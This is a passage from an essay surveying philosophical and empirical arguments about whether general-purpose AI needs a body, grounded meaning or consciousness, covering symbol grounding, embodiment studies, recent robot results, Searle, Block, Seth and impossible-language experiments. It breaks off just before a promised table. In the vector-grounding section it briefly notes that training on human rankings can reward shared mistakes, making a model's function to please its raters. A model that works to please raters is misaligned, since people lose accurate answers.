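Some people claim only that a body helps intelligence develop. Turing suggested in 1950 that people might give a machine good sense organs and teach it English as they would a child. The psychologists Linda Smith and Michael Gasser argued in 2005 that babies become intelligent by exploring a physical world with several senses at once, in the company of other people. If so, a machine without a body may learn more slowly or need more data. The claim doesn't rule out any kind of machine, because there may be other ways to learn.

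Others claim that some concepts depend on a body. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou holds that thinking about a hammer partly reactivates what it was like to see and swing one. According to *The Embodied Crossmodal Self Forms Language and Interaction*, a system without sensors can't experience properties such as "heavy" or "hot". If this is right, a system that has only read text can't have certain concepts, but a robot with a thermometer and a gripper still might.

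The boldest claim is that bodily activity is part of thinking. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch defended it in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which founded the school of enactivism. They argued that a creature's activity determines what its world contains for it, and that its mind doesn't build an inner picture of a ready-made world. In a small example of thinking through action, David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found in 1994 that Tetris players often rotate a falling piece on the screen to find out where it fits. Pressing the key takes about 0.3 seconds, while rotating the piece mentally takes about a second. If all thinking involves action, a computer that only calculates can't think, however much data it has. A machine that acts might still be able to think, unless thinking requires the activity of a living thing.

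None of these claims follows from materialism. Most materialists hold that a mind needs some physical basis, but a server is physical too. In a talk announced in the University of Minnesota's *Can minds be disembodied?*, the philosopher Hong Yu Wong asks whether having a physical basis is enough to count as having a body.

### A dictionary in an unknown language

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything to the computer itself, and not just to its users. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up the word for "horse" would lead only to more unfamiliar characters, which you could look up in turn without ever connecting any of them to a horse.

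He also proposed a solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises. A system could start with representations that aren't symbols. Some would copy what reaches its senses, such as the outline of a horse. Others would keep only the features that distinguish horses from other things. The system could attach the word "horse" to these features and learn "stripes" in the same way. It could then learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes", without ever seeing one. On this account, the system needs direct contact with the world only to learn a basic stock of words.

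Harnad never thought that grounding was beyond machines. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with ChatGPT, he distinguishes a Turing test that covers only conversation from one that also covers what a robot can do with the things it talks about. In the published version, he says that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, meaning a connection between their words and what they sense and do. He suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from constraints in human language that show up at very large scale.

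The roboticist Luc Steels went further in a paper titled "The symbol grounding problem has been solved". In his naming games, one robot chooses an object that both can see and says an invented word for it, and another robot guesses which object it meant. Both then adjust their vocabularies according to whether the guess was right. After many rounds, the robots share names for the things in front of them, without any person interpreting the words. Others aren't persuaded. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) concludes that none of the many proposed solutions really explains how a symbol comes to be about something.

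### The octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) apply Harnad's symbol grounding problem to language models. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. To understand an expression, a listener has to work out the speaker's intent. The training data of a model trained only to predict text contains many expressions but not the intents behind them, so they argue that the model can't learn the relation between the two.

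In Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar messages. Finally a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus can't help. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it roughly the same question.

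The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about ability, namely that a system trained only on text will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. The prediction has held up poorly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) notes that language models often give plausible answers about coconut catapults, and retells the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. A learner that has picked up general patterns doesn't need to memorise every reply, whereas Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many because people always have new things to say. Language models also learn from far more text than the two people's messages available to the octopus, including books about levers, knots and bears. The amount of text clearly makes a large difference to the answers, although Bender and Koller say it makes no difference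 in principle.

They argue that, similarly, a model that has seen only Java programs, and never what they do when they run, shouldn't be able to work out a program's output. They accept that real collections of code include tests that pair inputs with outputs, and that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. Their argument also doesn't cover systems that learn from photographs, or from data about whether a conversation achieved its purpose. Most current chatbots have had training beyond predicting text, so the argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to them.

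Bender and Koller add that children don't learn language just by hearing it. Dutch children who watch German television don't learn German from it. In one experiment, English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person who played with them, but not from recordings. These findings are good evidence that human children need interaction, but weaker evidence about machines, which learn from far more words than any child hears.

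### Can a list of numbers refer to anything?

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether such vectors can refer to things in the world, as the word "Paris" refers to a city. They distinguish this sense of "grounding" from others, such as linking words to sensory images. An image is also a representation, so linking a word to it doesn't explain what makes either of them about anything outside the system.

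In one thought experiment, implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network trained to predict these recordings would have very rich links between words, sights and movements. But it would never have encountered the objects itself. It would have only the data people produced by encountering them.

Some vectors learned from text match the structure of the world. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples of colour names with their RGB (red, green, blue) codes, such as [255, 0, 0] for red. It predicted the codes for other colour names fairly well, although it had learned only from text. A match of this kind isn't enough to make the vectors refer to colours, because the same vectors can easily match other things. If a model's vectors for red, orange and yellow lie in a row, they match those colours, but they also match small, medium and large.

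Many philosophers, including Coelho Mollo and Millière, set two further requirements for representation. First, the representation must carry information about its object, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, it must have acquired the job of representing that object, so that it can be wrong. A cell in the visual system that evolved to detect edges is wrong if it fires when there is no edge, but smoke can't misrepresent fire because it never acquired the job of representing it.

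Language models learn about the world second-hand, from people who have seen it. Most people learn about enriched uranium the same way, and their words still refer to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback can give a model the function of representing the world, which reference requires. In this stage of training, people rank a model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-ranked answers more likely. When people rank for truthfulness, the standard for a good answer depends on how the world is.

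This is a reasonable case, but the human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they share a mistake, training rewards the mistake, so a critic can say that the model's function is to please its raters. In reply to a related worry, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system can often be wrong and still have the function of being right. Training on problems whose answers a program can check avoids much of the difficulty, because the result of the check doesn't depend on what anybody believes.

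Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system doesn't need a body to refer to things in the world, and that having a body isn't enough. In Google's SayCan system, a language model broke a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot carried out. The robot's successes and failures never changed the model, so its body did nothing to connect the model's vectors to apples. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything. For general-purpose AI, the more important issue is whether there are things a system can't do if it learns without a body.

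### Kittens, children and colour

Richard Held and Alan Hein published the classic experiment on movement and learning in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens largely in the dark. Most of the pairs spent three hours a day in a lit drum with striped walls, where one kitten walked around in a harness that moved a basket carrying the other. Both kittens saw much the same thing, but only the one walking controlled what it saw.

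After an average of about 30 hours in the drum, the walking kittens put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop. The carried kittens did none of these things reliably. Varela, Thompson and Rosch took the experiment as support for enactivism, because the carried kittens had the same visual input but behaved as if they couldn't see properly.

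The experiment shows that kittens need to connect what they see with what they do in order to guide their movements by sight. But it tested only visually guided movement, where a link between seeing and moving is most obviously useful. The carried kittens also behaved normally after two days of running around in the light, so their passive experience hadn't done lasting harm.

Human intelligence seems to depend less on movement. Children with severe forms of spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, may never crawl or walk. In 2002 Arpad von Gontard and colleagues reported that the average intelligence of 96 children and adolescents with the disease was normal. These children could look around, touch things and take part in family life, so the study doesn't show that a mind can develop without a body.

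Studies of people born blind can test what language can teach about a missing sense. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared sighted adults with about 20 adults who had been blind from birth. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas are more likely than two cars to be the same colour, and they gave similar reasons. They also reasoned in much the same way about the colours of invented objects. The blind participants understood how colour works better than they knew the colours of particular things, contrary to the philosopher John Locke's view that blind people could at most memorise facts about colour.

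Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, is a more extreme case. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas cited deaf-blind people's education as evidence that language can make up for missing senses. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev, in *What’s Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, object that Keller's education relied on the senses she still had, above all touch. They also recall a Soviet experiment in which four students graduated from Moscow State University. Officials said the students had been deaf and blind from birth, but all four had learned to speak before losing their sight and hearing, and each still had some sight or hearing.

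Language models can show what a language learner without any sensory experience could do, which human cases can't, because every human being who has learned a language has had some sensory experience.

### How a model's concepts compare with ours

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of four language models. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Some questions, such as how exciting a word is, had no direct connection with the senses. Others asked, for example, how much one experiences a flower by smelling it or by moving one's torso. Each model received instructions that closely followed those given to people and gave its ratings four times.

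The researchers measured how well each model agreed with individual people and how well people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| What the ratings concern | Dimensions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the senses nor movement | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
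| The senses | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A second analysis compared how the models and people group words. For example, people place pasta closer to noodles than to roses, even though pasta and roses both smell strongly. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 matched people least on movement. Google's two models matched people about equally badly on the senses and movement.

GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on images as well as text, were closer to people on dimensions related to vision. Training on images is a plausible reason, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Gemini still didn't match people on any of the six senses. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* tested whether models trained on images pick up visual details that a sentence only implies. For instance, a nail hammered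 into a wall is horizontal, while one hammered into a floor is vertical. The models were sensitive to implied colour and shape, but not to size or orientation.

These results concern older models. The more recent *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on a sample of human ratings substantially improves a model's ratings of sensory and motor associations. A model may therefore need only a modest amount of extra data to give more human-like ratings, and the data need not come from a body of its own.

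In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract words. People asked what comes to mind for "art" may think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Each model listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers by whether they concerned the senses and movement, feelings, social life, or associations with other words. They measured how consistently models and people used each category for the same nouns, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

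The best model scored 0.37, while two groups of people would score an estimated 0.97. A second experiment with different words gave 0.33 and 0.91. The models named too many verbal associations and too few feelings, and they resembled each other more than they resembled people. Larger models did not reliably do better. The human figures compare group averages, which hide much of the difference between individuals. But this can't explain why the models so consistently named too many verbal associations.

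The same models did much better when the researchers named a dimension, such as sound, emotion or morality, and asked how strongly a noun relates to it. The best model scored 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 for people, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the information is largely available to the models, but that when answering freely, the models don't draw on it as people do.

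These studies are good evidence that language models' concepts differ from ours, especially concepts involving the senses, movement and feelings, but they provide much less evidence about ability. There is no correct set of associations for "justice", and a model that links the word to courts more readily than to anger may still draft a sound contract. The difference could matter more in fiction writing or physiotherapy, but models would have to be tested on that work to find out.

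### The case that AGI needs a body

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue directly that AGI needs a body. They accept that systems without one already match people at some intellectual tasks, but deny that general intelligence can emerge in this way. They give three main reasons:

- The robots that people most want from AGI have to act in the physical world, and a robot the size of a child must plan differently from one the size of a truck.
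- Even abstract planning depends on physical facts. A route is no use if the ceiling is too low or the floor can't bear the load.
- A description leaves out most of what it describes. "Pork belly can be eaten" assumes that somebody has cooked it, that it is clean and that the eater's religion allows it.

They add that there is no agreed test for AGI, so experts will be convinced only when a robot copes with the uncontrolled real world for a long time. They think ordinary life, which billions of people manage without professional qualifications such as a law degree, demands the full range of human intelligence.

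The first reason is sound if AGI must be able to do housework and plumbing. Efimov and colleagues go further and define AGI as the ability of a robot to work in both physical and virtual settings, with and without words, so AGI needs a body by definition. But general-purpose AI only has to be competent across a wide range of cognitive tasks, many of which people do at a desk.

The other two reasons show that a system needs information about the physical world, but it doesn't always have to collect that information firsthand. A van driver can learn a bridge's height from a sign. Tan and Jaiswal point out that our knowledge of which bananas are safe to eat ultimately comes from people who have eaten bananas, but someone who has never tasted one can still learn it from them. When nobody has written the information down, as with the weight of a particular box, a system needs some way to find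 out.

The main reply is that even if every argument in Tan and Jaiswal's paper were correct, it would rule out text-only systems but not robots. In terms of the four questions, the barrier doesn't apply to every kind of machine we could build. Tan and Jaiswal would agree, since they want researchers to build embodied robots. Their definition of embodiment even allows a simulated body in a virtual environment.

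### What robots have learned to do

Until recently, most robots either repeated fixed movements or learned one narrow skill. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported results for π0.5, a network that takes in camera images and a spoken or written request and produces movements. Its training data included about 400 hours of robots doing housework in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The company tested it in homes that weren't in the training data, where it put dishes in the sink, put away clothes and did other chores lasting 10 to 15 minutes. It sometimes failed, but it did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home.

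Google DeepMind reported in September 2025 that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could transfer skills between bodies. A humanoid robot performed tasks that the training data had shown only on a pair of table-mounted arms. The details of a body matter for control, as Tan and Jaiswal say, but a system evidently doesn't have to relearn everything for each new body.

Robots also test how much a learner has to act for itself. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could pick up and move unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar laboratories, and Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80%. Like Held and Hein's carried kittens, it needed some link between seeing and moving, but it learned much by watching. Practice still helps, though. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence let a later model,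 π*0.6, learn from its own attempts and from human corrections. This more than doubled the rate at which it completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures.

In January 2026 the company Figure released a video of a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher over about four minutes. Figure says the robot had no human help. Companies choose which demonstrations to publish, so independent contests are more informative. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which set 50 long household tasks in a simulated home, the winning system scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Robots remain far behind people at ordinary physical work, although they no longer need separate programming for every room.

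### A body with nothing at stake

Many enactivists would say that these robots have the wrong kind of body. Evan Thompson argued in *Mind in Life* (2007) that minds grow out of the way living things maintain themselves. A bacterium swims towards sugar because it must constantly take in material to rebuild itself, and sugar is food because it meets this need. Enactivists call this activity "sense-making". A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery is low, but its parts stay together whether or not it gets there, and the low battery is a problem only for its users. On this view, adding cameras and arms to a computer doesn't produce a mind, because nothing is good or bad for the machine itself.

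This is a real difference between present robots and animals. To show that it rules out general-purpose AI, enactivists have to name an ability that depends on it. One candidate is adapting to damage or unexpected change, which an animal must do to survive. In 2000 Ezequiel Di Paolo, himself an enactivist, tested this with a simulated robot that moved towards lights. Each artificial neuron changed its connections only when its activity left a set range, much as a body reacts when its temperature is wrong. When Di Paolo swapped the left and right light sensors, the robot at first moved away from the lights. The swap pushed its neurons out of range, their connections changed, and after a long time the robot could approach the lights again. Di Paolo had chosen the range and the robot was not alive, but it still recovered from a change it had never encountered.

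Another candidate, which Roli and colleagues also stress, is having one's own goals. But a general-purpose AI can take its goals from its users, just as a good plumber takes on the jobs customers choose.

Enactivists can also say that a robot might do everything a person does and still not think, because nothing matters to it. On this view, something must be alive to have a mind, or perhaps to be conscious, but the robot would still have every ability a person has. Suppose a robot nurse turned its patients on time, noticed when one was in pain and knew when to fetch a doctor. An enactivist who expects it to fail at some other part of the job has to describe a situation in which having its own needs would make it a better nurse, and explain why its designers couldn't get the same result by making the patients' needs its goals.

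## Understanding, consciousness and ability

A robot might do all of a nurse's work but, on the enactivist view, understand none of it. The best-known argument for separating performance from understanding is in the philosopher John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*.

### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with a book of instructions in English. People outside push Chinese characters under the door. He finds the shapes in the book, follows the instructions and pushes other characters back out. The book is in effect a computer program, and it is so good that the people outside take his replies for a native speaker's. Searle argued as follows:

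1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then whoever runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program in the room.
3. Searle doesn't understand Chinese.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

Searle was attacking what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program would literally have a mind. He assumed that the room's replies are perfect, so his argument can't show that a computer will ever give a worse answer than a person. If somebody pushed a legal question under the door, the room would return sound legal advice. This differs from Bender and Koller's octopus, whose replies reveal its lack of understanding when the bear arrives.

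The story also makes the work sound much easier than it would be. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one operation a second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. This is a reason to distrust our sense of what such a room could understand, though it doesn't refute Searle.

### Three replies

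According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this doesn't follow. If someone asked in Chinese about his favourite food, the answer would depend on the program and might not match his own tastes, so there could be two minds in one head. Searle found this absurd, but he didn't have the independent argument against it that step 4 requires.

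The robot reply is that the room lacks contact with the world, an idea close to symbol grounding. Proponents argue that if the program ran in a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols would have meaning. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026), who side with Searle, quote his answer that this "adds nothing by way of understanding". The man inside the robot would receive more symbols from the camera and send more symbols to the motors without knowing what any of them stood for. Searle also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

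The third reply supposes that the program simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered by imagining a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because they would copy the pattern of the neurons' firing without the brain's power to produce understanding. He never explained what this power consists of, but he thought that brains are machines and that other machines with equivalent powers could think.

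### A conversation looked up in a table

Searle was vague about what his rule book contained. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose method is plainly stupid. Its programmers work out in advance everything a judge could type in an hour's conversation and store a sensible reply to each in a table. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply.

At 20 words a minute, the judge would type 1,200 words in an hour, or about 7,200 characters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character of English carries roughly one bit of information, because context makes most letters easy to guess. The judge could therefore type about 2^7,200, or 10^2,167, different sensible things in that hour, and the table needs at least one entry for each. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Even if each entry took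 only one atom, there would be too few atoms to cover much more than two minutes of typing.

Block concluded that behaviour alone can't make a system intelligent, since all the intelligence in the machine's replies came from its programmers. This is a good objection to defining intelligence as the ability to pass a conversational test, but a much weaker one to treating conversation as evidence of intelligence. Nobody could build the table, so a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge chooses must produce its replies another way, using regularities in language and in the world. A machine could still pass a short test with predictable questions by using answers its makers had stored.

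Like Searle, Block was concerned with how a machine gets its answers. His machine would be perfectly competent for an hour, after which it could not respond at all.

### Does consciousness require life?

Searle called his own position biological naturalism. The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the name for the view that only living things, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) takes intelligence to be what a system can do, and consciousness to be having experiences, so that it feels like something to be that system.

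The same computer program can run on different hardware, but Seth argues that nobody can separate a brain's activity from its material in this way. Some neurons appear to fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds, so the same spike both carries a signal and helps protect the cell. Nitric oxide, which neurons use to communicate, passes freely through cell membranes, and a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Living cells also continually rebuild themselves. Seth suggests that experience arises from the predictions an organism uses to keep itself alive. He presents these points as grounds for doubting that digital AI could be conscious, but doesn't claim to have proved it impossible.

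The critical essay *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* uses the philosopher Leonard Dung's summary of Seth's argument, which says that Seth must find a feature only living things can have and then show that consciousness requires it. The essay quotes Matthias Michel's objection to the second step, which is that sponges, bacteria and yeast regulate themselves by the principle Seth appeals to, and that people keep breathing under general anaesthetic. Eric Schwitzgebel disputes the first step, arguing that a robot could also maintain and rebuild itself. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, also doubts that most of Seth's features are unique to living things, although he thinks the view deserves research. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a biological approach but considers Seth's reliance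 on prediction "probably a wrong turn".

Despite these objections, consciousness may still depend on some feature of life that nobody has identified yet. But Seth sees much less of an obstacle to machine intelligence. He says that because intelligence is about doing, an accurate enough simulation of it may count as real intelligence. He adds that some biological forms of intelligence might be impossible to simulate.

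### The abstraction fallacy

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a stronger claim that doesn't rely on biology. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that no computation could produce experience, because computation is only a description that people apply to physical events. He has said that the paper doesn't reflect his employer's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

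Campero and colleagues illustrate Lerchner's argument with a circuit that has two inputs and one output. The output is 5 volts only when both inputs are. If 5 volts means 1 and 0 volts means 0, the circuit computes "A and B". If the labels are swapped, the same circuit computes "A or B". Physics determines the voltages but not the labels. Lerchner holds that only a being with experiences can supply the labels, because concepts come from experience. He concludes that computation depends on consciousness and so can't create it. He compares a computer simulating a mind to one simulating photosynthesis, which makes no glucose.

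The blog post *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* replies that thinking is information processing, so a machine that does the processing isn't merely imitating thought. The post also relays Alex Bogdan's objection that Lerchner treats having a concept as already requiring consciousness, which risks settling the issue by definition.

Chalmers and Piccinini reply to Searle that an object's causes and effects determine what it computes. Their reply also applies to Lerchner, because the circuit's pattern of causes stays the same however its states are labelled. Lerchner answers that the pattern too depends on someone deciding to treat 4.9 and 5.1 volts as the same state. Bishop and Nasuto agree, and add that observers also choose where the system begins and ends. But the circuit's next stage responds the same way to both voltages whether or not anyone is watching, so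 this grouping doesn't seem to depend on an observer.

Even if Lerchner is right about computation, his argument shows only that a program couldn't make a chip conscious. The chip might still be conscious for some physical reason, and he thinks a suitable non-biological system could be. He finds no reason to believe this of silicon, but that doesn't prove that digital machines can't be conscious. He doesn't expect a lack of consciousness to limit what they can do, and describes a future AGI as a "highly sophisticated, non-sentient tool".

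### How strong are the objections?

Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to digital consciousness by how much each would rule out if it were correct.

| Strength | What the objection claims | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consciousness depends on something besides computation, but a digital system might still have it | 5 | Consciousness arises from the way living things maintain themselves |
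| 2 | There are serious practical obstacles to digital consciousness | 3 | The brain's levels of organisation are too intertwined to reproduce easily |
| 3 | Digital consciousness is impossible | 6 | Consciousness depends on the physical pattern of causes in the hardware |

Campero and colleagues also sort the objections by Marr's three levels. Only three of the 14 are about what a system can do: the argument from Gödel's theorem, Landgrebe and Smith's argument about complex systems, and the claim that the computation would take too long. Nearly all of the other 11 could be correct and a machine could still match people at any task. A partial exception is the claim that consciousness needs analogue processing, since some analogue devices can in theory compute things that digital ones can't. Campero and colleagues say nobody knows whether brains compute such things.

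### Does any ability require consciousness?

An objection to machine consciousness would count against general-purpose AI if some important ability required consciousness. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* lists three functions that Seth associates with consciousness: adapting quickly to new situations, judging one's own thinking (metacognition) and learning from little data.

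Adapting to a new situation often means combining familiar steps in an unfamiliar order. In 2009 Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene showed people digits so briefly that they often reported seeing nothing. On those trials, people still did better than chance at a single operation, such as judging whether the digit was larger than 5. When they had to add 2 first and then compare the result with 5, they did no better than guessing. Dehaene proposes that combining the steps requires consciousness, which makes information available to many parts of the brain at once, so that one process can pass its result to another. But a brief flash also produces a weaker signal, which may not last long enough for a second step. And a pocket calculator can do both steps, though hardly anyone thinks it is conscious.

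Some evidence on metacognition comes from blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they can't see. In 2007 Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked a patient known as GY whether a pattern had appeared in the blind part of his visual field, and then to bet on his answer. He was right about 70% of the time but bet high on only about half of his correct answers. He apparently had the information without knowing it, which suggests that awareness and metacognition go together in people. Machines can have at least a basic form of metacognition. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models could often estimate how likely their own answers were to be correct.

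The clearest experiment on learning tests whether people can connect events separated in time. Robert Clark and Larry Squire played volunteers a tone and then blew a puff of air at their eyes. When the tone was still playing as the puff came, people learned to blink at the tone whether or not they had noticed the connection. When the puff came half a second or more after the tone ended, only those who had noticed the connection learned. However, fruit flies can learn to avoid a smell that ended seconds before a shock, so anyone who thinks such learning requires consciousness must accept that flies are conscious. As for learning from very few examples, in 2020 GPT-3 could already use an invented word in a sentence after reading a single definition of it.

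These experiments show at most that human brains do certain things only when the person is aware of them, not that every system has to work the same way.

Some theories imply that two systems can have the same abilities even if only one of them is conscious. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly a system's physical parts affect one another, and a network in which signals only travel forwards has none. Campero and colleagues describe three networks, each with three on-off units, that all produce an output after eight pulses. They behave identically, but the theory counts one as a highly integrated whole and another as no whole at all. More generally, engineers can replace a loop that runs 1,000 times with 1,000 layers in a row and get the same outputs. The theory is very controversial, but if it is right, an unconscious machine could do anything a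 conscious one can do in a limited time. Chalmers argues more generally using "zombies", exact physical copies of people that behave identically but have no experience. He thinks zombies are logically possible, but he doesn't think any exist.

Functionalists think that what makes something a mind is what its parts do, so they deny that zombies are possible. On their view, anything organised in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of. If some ability did require consciousness, a machine organised that way would have both the consciousness and the ability.

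Consciousness is therefore a barrier to general-purpose AI only if an important ability requires it and no machine we could build would be conscious. Searle and Lerchner don't support either claim. They allow for machines that perform perfectly without consciousness, and for conscious machines made of the right materials.

Some biological critics come closer to the first claim. Seth cites arguments by Peter Godfrey-Smith and the philosopher Rosa Cao that replacing a person's neurons with silicon would change how the brain works, and Godfrey-Smith expects the person's behaviour to change too. They may well be right, but a change in behaviour wouldn't necessarily make the person worse at drafting contracts or repairing code.

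## Language, causal reasoning and invention as human faculties

Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, but they can test whether a machine has learned a language, identified a cause or proved a new theorem. Critics have claimed that only humans have these abilities. Guerzhoy recommends making such claims precise, because no evidence can refute a theory with enough nuance. He sorts them into claims that a task is uncomputable, intractable, unlearnable from a feasible amount of data, beyond what a language model can represent, or not computation at all. He also points to an experiment with artificial languages that tested a prediction of a sceptical theory.

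### Languages that nobody speaks

The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that children learn language quickly because an inborn "universal grammar" limits which languages they can learn. He argues that rules in human languages depend on how words group into phrases. To turn "The man who is tall is here" into a question, English speakers move the "is" of the main clause to the front, not the first "is" in the sentence. A rule such as "put 'not' after the third word" is easy to state, but linguists in this tradition consider a language built on such rules impossible for humans.

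In a 2023 New York Times essay, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Taken literally, this means that machines can learn more than people can, which is a weak reason to doubt their generality. The more serious objection is that they need far more data than children do. Felin and Holweg estimate in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that a child hears about 36.5 million words in five years. The largest models of early 2024 trained on an estimated 13 trillion tokens, roughly 350,000 times as many.

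Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim about impossible languages. They altered a collection of English texts in various ways and trained the small version of GPT-2 from scratch on each one. They repeated the training five times per language with different random starting points. Their alterations were of three kinds, shown here with whole words although the researchers mostly moved tokens:

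- Shuffles put a sentence's words in a new order. One version takes every other word first, so "The old cat sat on my chair" becomes "The cat on chair old sat my". Another uses a fixed scrambled order for each sentence length, and the most extreme scrambles every sentence at random.
- Reversals turn round the whole sentence, or only the part after a randomly placed marker.
- Counting rules delay the verb's ending by four words, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf -s".

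The researchers measured learning by perplexity. If a model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing at random among 20 options.

GPT-2 learned ordinary English best. It did worst on random shuffles, followed by the fixed order for each sentence length. The gap from English was much smaller for reversals and smaller still for counting rules. In a closer test of the counting rules, GPT-2 gave correctly placed verb endings the highest probability in the English-like version, but it learned the counting rules too. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learns natural languages better because words that help predict each other are usually close together in them.

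GPT-2 did not learn all the languages equally well, contrary to Chomsky's claim. But Bowers and Mitchell reply in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that it learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English. A random shuffle has no order to learn, and a different scramble for every sentence length amounts to many languages at once, so any learner would find these hard. Futrell and Mahowald, who also co-wrote the original study, answer in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that every altered version was harder than English. Both descriptions fit the results, and the disagreement is about how large a gap in difficulty should count.

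Later experiments have made the gap look less dependable. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The model did better on the real language in 28 of the 54 comparisons, when about 27 would be expected if it had no preference. It did better on the real language in eight of nine comparisons with a version that swapped neighbouring words, but in only two of nine with full reversal. Ziv and colleagues divided text into tokens differently from Kallini's group and changed some training settings, which they admit could have affected the outcome.

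*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that the same small model learned ordinary text much better than reversed text, with final errors of 0.83 and 1.81 respectively. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and Kallini's group found only a small gap between ordinary and reversed text across five runs.

Most of these languages are easier for larger models. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with Llama and Qwen models up to about 120 times its size. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on an altered version than on the matching control.

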